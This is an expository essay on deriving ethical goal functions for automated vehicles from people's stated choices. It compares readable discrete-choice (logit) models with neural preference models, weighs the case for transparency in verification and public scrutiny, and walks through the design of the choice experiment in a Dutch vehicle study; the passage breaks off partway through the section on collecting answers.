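# Interpretable choice models and machine-learned preference models as ethical goal functions

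## What an ethical goal function is and how choices can supply one

An ethical goal function is a formula that scores each outcome a machine could bring about by how ethically acceptable it is. Designers build one into an autonomous system, such as an automated vehicle, for the system to maximise. Researchers can derive the formula from people's choices. They describe pairs of outcomes to respondents, record which outcome each respondent prefers, and fit a function that reproduces the pattern. This function can be a discrete choice model, which is a compact formula from economics with weights that anyone can read, or a machine-learned model such as a neural network, which often predicts the choices better but has internal numbers that a reader can't interpret.

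### What the function does inside the machine

An automated vehicle with an ethical goal function might have to choose between braking, swerving and carrying on. It simulates the probable outcome of each action and describes that outcome by its attributes, which are morally relevant features such as how badly someone gets hurt or whether the vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The goal function turns each description into a number, and the vehicle carries out the action with the highest number. It repeats this process as new information comes in. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) sets out this sequence for a function estimated from survey choices.

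The goal function only scores outcomes, so a vehicle that mispredicts where a cyclist will be can act terribly even if its goal function is flawless. Because predictions are uncertain, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. To compare a small chance of a death with a near-certain minor injury, the system has to weight each outcome's score by its probability.

Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) argue in *Telling autonomous systems what to do* that nobody can write a procedure for every failure and every situation, because there are too many combinations of states and actions. They propose that humans instead give the machine a goal function that specifies the utility of every possible outcome and includes rules, norms and moral values. Such a function extends to situations nobody listed, but only if its attributes capture what matters in them.

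### Augmented utilitarianism

Leon Kester and Nadisha-Marie Aliman developed the ethical version of this idea in several papers. *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations* (2019) sets out the basic requirement that people state their ethical conceptions as quantities a machine can use. Aliman and Kester then proposed a framework for writing ethical goal functions in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019).

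Aliman and Kester start from classical utilitarianism, which judges an action by the happiness it produces and scores it as U(s'), where s' is the state of the world after the action. They see a risk of "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the letter of a goal in a way that horrifies the people who set it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a machine told to make us smile that paralyses human faces into permanent grins. A better definition of the goal helps only partly. A machine told to maximise a psychologist's measure of flourishing, rather than happiness, could still run a secret genocide until the few uninformed survivors all flourish. Aliman and Kester trace the failure to the people who assign the scores. These people rate end states as if they were remote observers and leave out their own present revulsion at how the world would get there, even though that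 revulsion is what makes the result perverse.

So they replace U(s') with U_x(s, a, s'), which scores the whole transition from a starting state s, through an action a, to a resulting state s', as a particular person x judges it. They include x because moral judgments vary with culture, biography and much else. They cite the Moral Machine experiment, a survey about whom an automated vehicle should spare, which found large cultural differences. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, add a psychological argument. According to the theory of dyadic morality, people condemn an act to the degree that they see an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. A function with no information about agent, act or victim therefore lacks information that people use to make moral judgments. If two manoeuvres cause the same injury and only one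 involves running a red light, a score based on injuries alone rates them equally, though most people would judge them differently.

A utilitarian could reply that a full enough description of the final state would cover how it came about, including the red light. The dispute may then be partly about where to record that information. In practice, someone has to put the red light on the list of attributes either way.

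Aliman and Kester make other additions to the classical theory. They would base utility on a scientific measure, such as well-being. They would correct for people's poor predictions of how future events will feel by letting them experience simulated events, for instance in virtual reality. They would also have society revise the function as its views and scientific knowledge change. They describe the result as combining virtue ethics, which looks at the agent, duty-based ethics, which looks at the action, and consequentialism, which looks at the outcome.

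All this is an argument, not an experimental result. Its authors concede that any real function can only approximate the ideal, because nobody can collect judgments on every possible future. A function built on six attributes cannot account for a terrible outcome that none of the six describes, however carefully people chose the weights.

### Where the weights come from

The simplest goal function of this kind, in the notation of Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, is a weighted sum:

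U(x) = Σ w_i u_i(A_i(x))

Here x is a state of the world (no longer a person), A_i(x) is the level of attribute i in that state, u_i converts that level into a number, and w_i is the attribute's weight. The u_i and w_i encode every ethical judgment not already made in choosing the attributes.

Aliman and Kester imagined setting the weights by something like a vote. Each member of society would divide a fixed total of weight among measurable factors, and the societal function would add everyone's contributions together. People would need to agree only on which factors are admissible, how to add them up and how to check the result afterwards, and could still disagree about the weights.

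In a choice experiment, respondents choose between whole outcomes instead of stating weights, and the analyst estimates the weights that make those choices most probable. Gros and colleagues favour this method because people often struggle to articulate their preferences, and because rating one attribute by itself does not show how much of another attribute a person would give up for it. They acknowledge that the scenarios are hypothetical and that respondents may fall back on a shortcut when a choice is complicated. The simplest models also pool all the answers into one set of weights, so the result is an average that no longer represents the particular person judging, the x in U_x.

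### Random utility and the logit formula

Inferring scores from choices requires a theory of how scores produce choices. The theory must allow people to sometimes choose the option with the lower score, because people disagree and contradict themselves, and a single contrary answer would refute a model that ruled this out. The standard solution goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, writes the utility of an option as U = V + ε, where V is a systematic part that depends on the option's measured attributes and ε is a random part. The chooser takes the option with the highest U.

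With two options, then, a person chooses A when V_A + ε_A is larger than V_B + ε_B, which is the same as saying that ε_B − ε_A is smaller than V_A − V_B. The probability of choosing A depends on how the random parts vary. Thurstone assumed the normal bell curve, which leads to the probit model and to heavy computation once there are many options. McFadden showed that a different curve makes the algebra collapse. If the random parts are independent and each falls below any value y with probability exp(−exp(−y)), a distribution now usually known as the Gumbel, then

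P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

This is the logit formula. With more options, the denominator simply gains a term for each.

Suppose that option A has the vehicle run a red light, option B leaves a pedestrian with lasting trauma, and the two are otherwise alike. If the red light has a weight of −1 and the trauma a weight of −2 (both numbers are invented), then V_A = −1 and V_B = −2. Since exp(−1) is about 0.368 and exp(−2) about 0.135, P(A) = 0.368 / 0.503, or 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 percent of choices will be for A. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 9 and 8 would also give 0.73. If both weights doubled, the trauma would still count for twice as much as the red light, but the gap would grow to 2 and the prediction to 0.88. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistent the choices are, while their ratio expresses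 the moral trade-off.

*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, contrasts two interpretations of the random part. Psychologists treated choice itself as probabilistic, while McFadden treated each person's choice as determinate and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about people and options. McFadden notes that the two are formally equivalent, because one person who draws a new utility function for every choice produces the same probabilities as a population whose members have fixed but different utility functions.

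The formula gives running the red light the same 73 percent probability whether respondents waver or hold firm but different values. This is convenient for an economist forecasting bus ridership, but in a goal function it hides a moral difference. The machine maximises V, so it runs the light every time. That fairly reflects which way respondents lean if they were wavering, but if they hold firm and different values, 27 percent of them think the machine is wrong every time. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated answers from the same people.

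The formula also has a known flaw with three or more options. In McFadden's illustration, people split evenly between a bicycle and a pony, and are then offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour. We would expect the pony to keep its half of the choices, but the logit formula gives each option a third because it doesn't account for the similarity between the bicycles.

### One formula, two ways to compute V

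Nothing in the logit formula dictates where V comes from, and this is the point at which the two families of model part. A standard choice model writes V as a weighted sum of attributes, as in the red-light example. A learned preference model passes the attributes through a neural network and takes V to be whatever comes out. The rest can stay the same. van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning*, give a small dictionary between the fields in which the multinomial logit function of the economists is the "softmax" function of machine learning, and "estimation" is "training". A network that scores each option separately even inherits the problem of the two bicycles. (Some learned models, random forests among them, output choice probabilities without computing a V at all, so the parallel is cleanest for neural networks.)

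The difference in V is still large. In a plain weighted sum, running a red light lowers the total by the same amount whether the swerve saves a child or a parked scooter. An analyst who suspects that the amount should depend on what is saved can add a term for the combination, but a network can learn such a pattern from the data without anyone proposing it. In principle, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, though van Cranenburgh and colleagues caution that this would take vast amounts of data and computation in practice.

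A fitted choice model gives the sign of each weight, its margin of error, and the trade-off ratio between any two weights, which a reader can check against outside knowledge. In transport research, for instance, the weight on travel time divided by the weight on cost should be close to the average wage. Estimation software reports weights even when the model is wrong, but van Cranenburgh and colleagues state that the parameters are meaningful only if the model and the theory behind it are correct.

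A reader can obtain a neural network's predictions, its accuracy on choices it has not seen, and its score for any outcome. The reader can also learn from changing one attribute and observing how the score changes, and van Cranenburgh and colleagues call it a misconception that such models are useful only for prediction. But the result applies to that one comparison and may differ for the next. The network's internal parameters do not help explain its output, because the data do not determine a unique set of them. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of parameters but not the predictions. Analysts therefore rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output.

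### Predicting, describing, prescribing

The claim that a model captures people's moral preferences can mean at least three things, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

It may mean that the model predicts what people choose. To test this, researchers hold back some choices and count how many the model gets right. Most machine-learning work stops there, which is reasonable when the aim is a good recommendation.

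It may mean that the model describes how people decide, which is a much stronger claim. A respondent who looks only at physical harm can produce answers that a weighted sum of six attributes predicts fairly well, even though the respondent weighed nothing. Weights also mean different things in rival theories. In a utility model, a weight is the value of one more unit of an attribute. In a regret model, where people try to avoid being outdone by the option they rejected, it is the most that regret could change. Predicting choices well does not show which theory is true. But even if a weighted sum is wrong about human psychology, it exactly describes how a machine that maximises it decides, so the vehicle will treat one trauma as equal to two red lights however the respondents made their choices.

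It may instead mean that the model prescribes what a machine ought to do, which no amount of choice data can establish. If respondents consistently spared well-dressed pedestrians, an accurate model would reproduce that prejudice. Aliman and Kester call their framework non-normative and say that it identifies what a society should want an agent to do if that society wants to maximise expected utility. Someone still has to choose that goal and decide whose judgments count. Gros and colleagues would leave the judging to representatives appointed by a governance body or legislature. In their later vehicle study, they leave open whose preferences should guide the machine when people disagree.

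The tools do not come from ethics, either. *Models of moral decision making* (Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff, 2021) points out that choice modellers built their theories for consumers doing the best they can within a budget, not for people trying to do what is right. It nonetheless presents moral choice models as an obvious candidate for giving artificial agents a moral compass. That may be so, but using a model of people's moral choices to tell an agent what to do needs a separate justification, which people can debate only for the trade-offs they can see.

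The choice between a weighted sum and a network therefore depends on more than accuracy, though accuracy matters because a function that often mispredicts people's judgments is a poor stand-in for them. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that applied machine learning to choices, and most of those that compared the two approaches found that the learned model predicted new choices better. But most had compared it with the plain multinomial logit, not with the mixed logit, which lets weights vary between people and usually fits considerably better. It remains to be seen how much accuracy a readable function loses when the choices are moral ones, and what benefits its readability brings.

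## Deciding what transparency is for: verification and public scrutiny

People who want an ethical goal function to be readable usually want it for verification or for public scrutiny. Verification is the engineer's concern. Before a vehicle goes on the road, an engineer wants to check the function against a requirement, such as never accepting a serious injury to save time. Scrutiny concerns the people the vehicle might hit, carry or delay, who want to see the trade-offs it makes and to dispute them. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

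1. A machine that maximises a goal function acts on every trade-off in it, including the mistaken ones.
2. Counting how many new choices the function predicts correctly does not reveal all of those mistakes.
3. An engineer who can read the function can find such mistakes before deployment (verification).
4. The people a machine affects should be able to see and dispute its trade-offs, and for that they need a function someone can read (scrutiny).
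5. A post hoc explanation of an opaque function is not a reliable substitute for reading the function.
6. Making the function readable does not cost so much accuracy that the machine does more harm overall.

Therefore, the goal function should be readable.

Premise 1 is true by construction, but the others need defending. Premises 3 and 4 each support the conclusion independently, so someone who thinks the public should have no role in reviewing vehicle software could still accept the argument based on the engineer's needs.

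*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts a well-known medical example that illustrates Premise 2. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have withheld the care that was keeping patients with asthma alive. Tests on more data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem.

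A mistake in a goal function can also go unnoticed for a simpler reason, because accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose, using invented numbers, that function A mispredicts 20 percent of new choices, all of them close calls, while function B mispredicts 17 percent but sometimes prefers a death to a broken traffic rule. Nobody should install B, even though it is more accurate.

### A readable function and an explained one

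Lipton complains that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and distinguishes three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether we can prove that it reaches a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still classifies models by these properties. A multinomial logit with six clearly described attributes has all three. Decomposability matters most here, because engineers and critics want to examine particular trade-offs.

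With a post hoc explanation, the opaque model still makes the decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against relying on such explanations. Rudin argues that they "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are has little reason to trust it in any particular case.

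Suppose that a neural network selects a vehicle's manoeuvres, and the manufacturer publishes a linear approximation in which a lasting trauma counts for twice as much as a red light. An engineer might verify the approximation and a pedestrian might object to the ratio, but the vehicle uses neither. If the vehicle used a readable model instead, the manufacturer could publish the formula it runs.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An approximation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs, so ProPublica's could not settle whether COMPAS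 uses race. Rudin also describes COMPAS as secret rather than complicated, because its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the company released it, but the public cannot scrutinise even a readable model until someone publishes it.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It measures what an explanation loses by turning it into a predictor and comparing that predictor with the original model. The gap was small on the datasets it used, and the paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations performs well. That is good evidence that explanations carry information, but a small average gap can't establish that a vehicle will never make a particular trade-off. The paper also reports a bug, caught during development, that reversed every explanation because the code read the wrong entry in a popular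 explanation tool's output. Rudin had warned that anyone who adds an explanation has two models to troubleshoot.

Researchers can also look inside a network instead of approximating it. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small network on choices from the Moral Machine survey, and it predicted 77 percent of new choices correctly. They traced its bias against criminals almost entirely to the first of its two layers, and its preference for humans over animals mainly to the second. An engineer could use these findings to repair the network. But when the researchers disabled 45 neurons that appeared to carry the moral score, the network's agreement with a simple weighted scoring of the scenarios fell only from 92.1 to 90.8 percent. Most of the computation evidently happened elsewhere, so inspecting the network is still much less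 direct than reading a weight in a choice model.

### What reading adds to verification

The invented weights in the previous section were −1 for running a red light and −2 for leaving a pedestrian with lasting trauma. An engineer can check them against a requirement that the vehicle must run a red light rather than cause a trauma, all else being equal. The function passes because 2 is greater than 1. Since the function is a sum, whatever the two outcomes have in common cancels out, so this one comparison covers every situation the attributes can describe. If the vehicle were instead required to run three red lights rather than cause a trauma, and the function counted each light separately, the function would fail because the lights would total −3, and the engineer would know which weights to question.

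A network gives no such shortcut, because the effect of the red light may depend on every other attribute. The engineer can still test it by scoring every possible outcome. Six attributes with four levels each make 4,096 outcomes, which a computer can score almost at once. So an opaque function with few attributes can pass a thorough check without anyone understanding it. This stops working at around twenty attributes, which make about a trillion outcomes, and a continuous attribute such as speed makes it impossible to list every outcome.

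Brute force also covers only the requirements that someone thought to write down. Reading a model can reveal a problem nobody was looking for. While preparing the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) saw that their linear model of New York apartment prices added $350,000 per bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so they knew it would badly overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. They remark that such a case would have been harder to find with a black box.

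In *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) call interpretability a "debugging tool". They regard every moral decision as potentially high-stakes, so they assume every moral agent needs some interpretability and ask how much. They loosely rank the levels from black boxes through post hoc explanations and algorithmic transparency to decomposability, with the minimum level rising with the agent's scope and influence. A single-purpose agent needs guarantees about its behaviour, in the form of rules or probabilistic limits. A general-purpose agent also needs to explain its reasoning as it works.

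Their position only partly supports this conclusion. They concede that people can reasonably trust an agent without transparency on a narrow, well-defined task, though its risks are then much harder to assess. A vehicle's goal function arguably has one purpose, so proven limits on its behaviour might be enough, and readable weights would be only one way to prove them. But they ask for more when many copies of an agent act at once and when several groups have a stake in it, as with a fleet of cars. They describe their recommendations as general rules based on limited evidence.

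### What scrutiny requires

Lipton argues that a useful explanation of an automated decision must rest on claims that could turn out to be false and include a way to change the decision if they are. A trade-off ratio does well on the first requirement, because anyone can disagree with the statement that a trauma counts for as much as two red lights. People can also dispute what an opaque vehicle does, but only one incident at a time and usually after someone has been hurt.

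We have reason to ask for more transparency from a goal function than from a person, even though we accept judgments from people whose brains we can't read. Lipton similarly observes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. But we can question a judge and appeal, and one judge's peculiar values don't quickly spread to every courtroom, whereas a goal function installed in a million cars repeats the same mistake in all of them. Rudin adds that a company can profit from an opaque model without bearing the consequences of its individual errors, which weakens its incentive to look for them.

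Premise 4 also contains the political claim that affected people ought to have this power. No experiment can establish that claim, but researchers can test whether those people could use the power.

### Do people make use of a transparent model?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

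In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have been more accurate if they had. When the model overpriced the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected it less than people who could not. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices gave the same pattern. The researchers suspected that the displayed numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the last experiment, with 800 people, they added a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

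Newer studies are slightly more favorable to transparency. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals. About half saw plots of how each of six features contributed to the model's prediction. Among participants who had to decide in advance whether to rely on the model, 63.9 percent of those with the plots chose to, compared with 60.2 percent of those without. The average error was 108.8 bikes with the plots and 115.9 without them. Neither difference was significant, and the researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to reliably detect such a small effect on error. Letting people adjust the prediction by up to 50 bikes increased reliance much more, from 51.1 to 73.9 percent.

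In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) kept the bike task but deliberately weakened the model by training it on too little data. All 42 participants saw the plots, and they beat the model, with an average error of 99.3 bikes against its 120.6. They correctly answered 48 percent of questions about the model's behaviour, where guessing would give 20 percent, and 33 percent of questions about where it went wrong, where guessing would give 17 percent. But the study had no comparison group without plots, and participants had also practised with the true rental figures, so they may simply have known when people like to cycle.

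Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested skills that a critic of a goal function would need. Their 340 participants learned about a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. They studied a set of linear weights, a decision tree (rules) or a mixture of the two, each of which matched the network in 90 percent of the cases shown. They then tried to predict the network's answers and to flip an answer by changing one attribute. On wine, people with weights flipped the answer 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 26.8 percent for people with rules. On mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, rules were better for predicting the network (78.7 percent against 65.6 percent with the explanation in view). The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check, so the results describe only about half of those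 recruited.

A meta-analysis by Haag (2025), *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, found that people do better with explained AI support, but that the explanations are not the main reason. The journal version, Haag (2026), covers 4,589 participants. Explanations can also do harm. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which those who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong. The effects of explanations may vary partly because of what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations helped people detect deceptive text but helped little in judging whether a text was positive or negative, where they gave people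 almost no new information.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a visible model makes its users vigilant. They are weaker evidence against premise 3, because most participants were laypeople correcting one prediction after another. Nobody will correct a vehicle's goal function during a swerve. An engineer would inspect it at a desk, with time and software, and could deliberately look for unusual cases. There is little direct evidence about this kind of inspection, though, and the bathroom example is an anecdote. For public scrutiny, the results suggest that ordinary people can learn to predict what a model with very few weights will do, but that many will need help even with six.

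### Four objections

*The weights may misdescribe how people reason.* Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about who should receive a donated kidney and found that half used thresholds or other nonlinear adjustments (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). Weights also depend on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age and infancy. Similarly, the weight on a broken traffic rule might shift if the analyst added an attribute for who was at fault.

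This does not hurt verification, since the weights still describe the machine exactly, but it is more of a problem for public scrutiny. A reader who sees a ratio presented as society's values may defer to a number that no respondent would endorse. The publisher should present the weights as the machine's trade-offs and argue separately for any claim that they represent people's views.

Long lists of weights are hard to understand. Rudin cites an estimate that people can hold about seven things in mind, and Lipton thinks a large enough linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In the apartment experiments, participants who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between three weights and six, so people may be able to handle several weights before they have trouble.

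A list of forty weights is too long to hold in mind, but it is still decomposable. Software can check the sign of every weight, and a cyclist can look up the two that matter to a complaint. Once the analyst adds terms for combinations of attributes, though, the cyclist has to find every term that applies, and the list starts to lose its advantage over a neural network.

*The goal function's inputs may be opaque.* The goal function scores the outcomes the vehicle predicts, and those predictions depend on neural networks that process camera images. If those networks underestimate injuries to wheelchair users, the vehicle will behave as if wheelchair users mattered less, even if the goal function's weights are fair. Lipton's definition of decomposability requires that the inputs themselves be interpretable.

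I think this objection is correct, and it limits what anyone should claim for a readable goal function. Reading the weights verifies the vehicle's values but not its perception, though it does help to locate faults. If the vehicle records the attribute levels it predicted and the scores it computed, an investigator can tell whether a bad manoeuvre came from a wrong prediction or a wrong weight. Vijayaraghavan and Badea recommend keeping moral objectives separate from performance objectives for a similar reason. A single network that converted camera images directly into steering commands would make the two kinds of error very hard to tell apart.

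*An accurate opaque model may do less harm than a readable wrong one.* This objection challenges premise 6. Lipton takes it seriously and warns against giving up predictive power just to satisfy institutions that distrust new methods. Rudin answers that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules about age, sex and past offences predict re-arrest about as well. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results led the team to correct the data, which improved the predictions by more than that.

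Choice experiments produce the kind of data Rudin describes, since researchers choose the attributes for their meaning. But that doesn't guarantee that a readable model will predict as well as a black box. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box scored 0.917 and a readable model 0.900 on a measure of how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The learned models in van Cranenburgh and colleagues' review usually predicted better too.

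The harm from giving up a network's extra accuracy depends on which cases it improves. If the network does better only on close calls, losing it does little harm, because respondents were nearly indifferent between those outcomes. If it does better on cases involving deaths, premise 6 may fail, and the argument would fail with it. Rudin's fallback proposal suits this situation. It would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, so the developer would have to show what is gained by using the opaque one.

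### Who has to read the function

Vijayaraghavan and Badea divide the people who need interpretability into developers and end users. A pedestrian is neither, and has not agreed to any terms of service. A regulator needs something different because it must check the developer's claims independently.

| Who | What they must be able to do | What they need for it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Check the function against written requirements, notice problems that no requirement covers, and trace a bad manoeuvre to a prediction or a weight | The exact formula in the vehicle, with records of predicted attributes and scores |
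| Regulator | Repeat the engineer's checks independently, confirm that the published formula is the one in use, and judge whether an opaque model is worth its opacity | The formula, the choice data, and the accuracy of readable and opaque alternatives |
| Affected person | Find the trade-off that concerns them, anticipate what the vehicle would do in a given case, and object to a specific weight | A few trade-off ratios in plain language, worked cases, and someone obliged to answer |

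## Designing the choice experiment and fitting readable weights

Gros and colleagues published their vehicle study in December 2025 and call it a proof of concept. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, had them choose between pairs of outcomes, and fitted multinomial logit models to 2,088 answers. The study is small and several of its numbers should be interpreted with care, but it includes every step that a larger study would need.

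### Choosing the attributes

The researchers started from biomedical ethics, which has long dealt with who should get scarce treatment, and translated its concerns into traffic terms. In an earlier study, Gros and colleagues asked 100 people to read traffic scenarios and rate how relevant each attribute was, from 1 to 5. In critical scenarios, where someone's life was at stake, physical harm averaged 4.61, psychological harm 3.69 and social status only 1.86. Participants could also propose their own attributes, which is how environmental harm got onto the list.

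The choice experiment used six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the moral responsibility of the person at risk, "fair innings" (how much of a normal lifespan that person has already had), the legality of the vehicle's action, and environmental harm. The published ratings don't quite support the researchers' description of the first five as those that earlier participants consistently ranked as most relevant. Perceived vulnerability, such as a disability that makes it harder to get out of the way, came third in both critical (3.55) and everyday (3.27) scenarios, ahead of responsibility, fair innings and legality. Damage to the vehicle came second in everyday scenarios. The experiment included neither, and without vulnerability as an attribute, this goal function cannot give a wheelchair user extra protection, whatever its weights.

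Ratings are an easy way to shorten a list of attributes. Interviews are an alternative, and *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country* used them to select the attributes for a survey on fever treatment in India. It also helps to ask respondents about the attributes again at the end. When Gros and colleagues asked whether the six attributes completely defined the vehicle's decision, 19 percent of respondents said yes, 48 percent maybe and 33 percent no. In many of the comments, respondents asked for attributes that the researchers had dropped for simplicity.

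### Setting the levels

Each attribute has four levels, which the survey illustrated with examples:

| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None | Minor injury | Severe injury | Fatality |
| Psychological harm | None | Low distress | Moderate distress | Severe trauma |
| Moral responsibility | Full (ran into the road) | Partial (distracted) | None (on a crosswalk) | Victim of external factors (pushed) |
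| Fair innings | 80 or older | 50–70 | 20–49 | Child |
| Legality | Legal | Minor infraction (briefly entering a bus lane) | Moderate infraction (speeding by 10–20 km/h) | Severe violation (running a red light) |
| Environmental harm | Minimal | Low | Moderate | High |

Whoever writes the levels also decides which outcomes the vehicle can distinguish. A 75-year-old fits none of the age levels. None of the levels gives the number of people harmed, so the function scores one death and five deaths the same. More levels would fix this, but each one adds a weight that has to be estimated from the same set of answers.

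In a pilot with ten people, physical harm dominated every other attribute, so a task that set a death against a bruise would have revealed nothing about the others. The researchers therefore made two kinds of task. In critical tasks, both options involve a severe injury or a death, and in non-critical tasks both involve a minor injury or none. Pilot participants also found it incoherent for someone to die without distressing anyone, so critical tasks use only the top two levels of psychological harm. Another way to avoid absurd combinations is to merge attributes. *Patient preferences regarding treatment options for Waldenström's macroglobulinemia* combined the mode, frequency and place of treatment into one attribute so that nobody would be offered an intravenous drip at home.

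Because of the split, no respondent compared a severe injury with a minor one. Gros and colleagues fill this gap with a fixed rule, which the experiment did not test, that the vehicle always chooses the less severe group of harms.

### Building the tasks

Even with these restrictions, the levels can form 1,024 critical outcomes and 2,048 non-critical ones, which give about 524,000 and 2.1 million possible pairs, respectively. A full factorial design would include every combination, but in practice researchers pick a small fraction. The tutorial *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* describes a typical reduction from 432 possible profiles to 96, arranged in 48 pairs.

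The traditional way to pick the fraction is an orthogonal design, in which the levels of different attributes vary independently. This keeps their effects separable, which would be impossible if, for instance, every red-light violation in the survey also saved a child. An efficient design is instead chosen to estimate the weights precisely. For the most common kind, the D-efficient design, software searches for the set of tasks that minimises the determinant of the estimated weights' covariance matrix, a single measure of their overall uncertainty.

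To do this, the software needs a guess at the weights before anyone has answered. In a logit model, the information in a choice between two options is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first. This product is 0.25 when respondents split evenly and about 0.01 when 99 percent of them agree. Tasks are therefore more informative when respondents are closely divided, and predicting which tasks will divide them requires some estimate of what they value.

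An efficient design can lose its advantage if the guesses are bad. *An information ecology approach to preferences for online medical consultation platforms* used an orthogonal design because it had no reliable prior information. *Social Preferences for Orphan Drugs* ran a pilot designed with every guess set to zero, then used the pilot's estimates to design the main survey. Running a pilot seems better whenever there is money for one. Efficient designs are now the most common kind in at least one neighbouring field. Of the 25 choice experiments with a reported design method in the review *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, 13 used D-efficient or D-optimal designs and 7 used orthogonal or fractional factorial ones.

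The designer must also decide whether the tasks should detect combined effects. The review *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* recommends allowing for a few, because ignoring an effect can distort the estimated weights. Ethical judgments can involve such effects. For example, several of Gros and colleagues' respondents said that responsibility counted for less when the person at risk was a child, which a plain weighted sum cannot express.

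Gros and colleagues used the program Ngene to generate a D-efficient design of 30 tasks, 12 critical and 18 non-critical. Each person answered a random 24. The orphan-drug researchers divided 36 tasks into three fixed blocks of 12 and gave each person one block.

Twelve critical tasks are too few, by a calculation that does not appear in the paper. The critical model has to estimate 14 differences between levels: one each for physical and psychological harm, and three for each of the other four attributes. When people choose between options A and B, each task yields one independent number, the split between them, so twelve tasks cannot determine 14 unknowns. The opt-out makes the estimation formally possible, because the rate at which people reject both options is also informative. But respondents opted out only 72 times in the whole study, probably about 30 of them in critical tasks, so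 some of the critical weights must depend heavily on those few refusals.

More tasks would have helped, even with the same number of respondents. Spreading the same 2,088 answers over 120 tasks would have given about 17 answers per task and four times as many different comparisons. Respondents tire from the number of tasks they personally see, so a larger design need not have worsened the quality of their answers, which is the usual worry about large designs and one that *Preferences for Mobile App Features* raises. The drawback is that 17 answers give a rougher picture of how far people agree about any one task.

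### Collecting and screening the answers

Respondents saw a table with two options and a "no choice" column. In Gros and colleagues' published example, both options cause a minor injury and low distress, and neither victim is to blame. Option 1 harms a victim of external factors who has lived a full life, and involves a minor infraction and high environmental harm. Option 2 harms someone in the middle of life, and involves a severe violation and minimal environmental harm.

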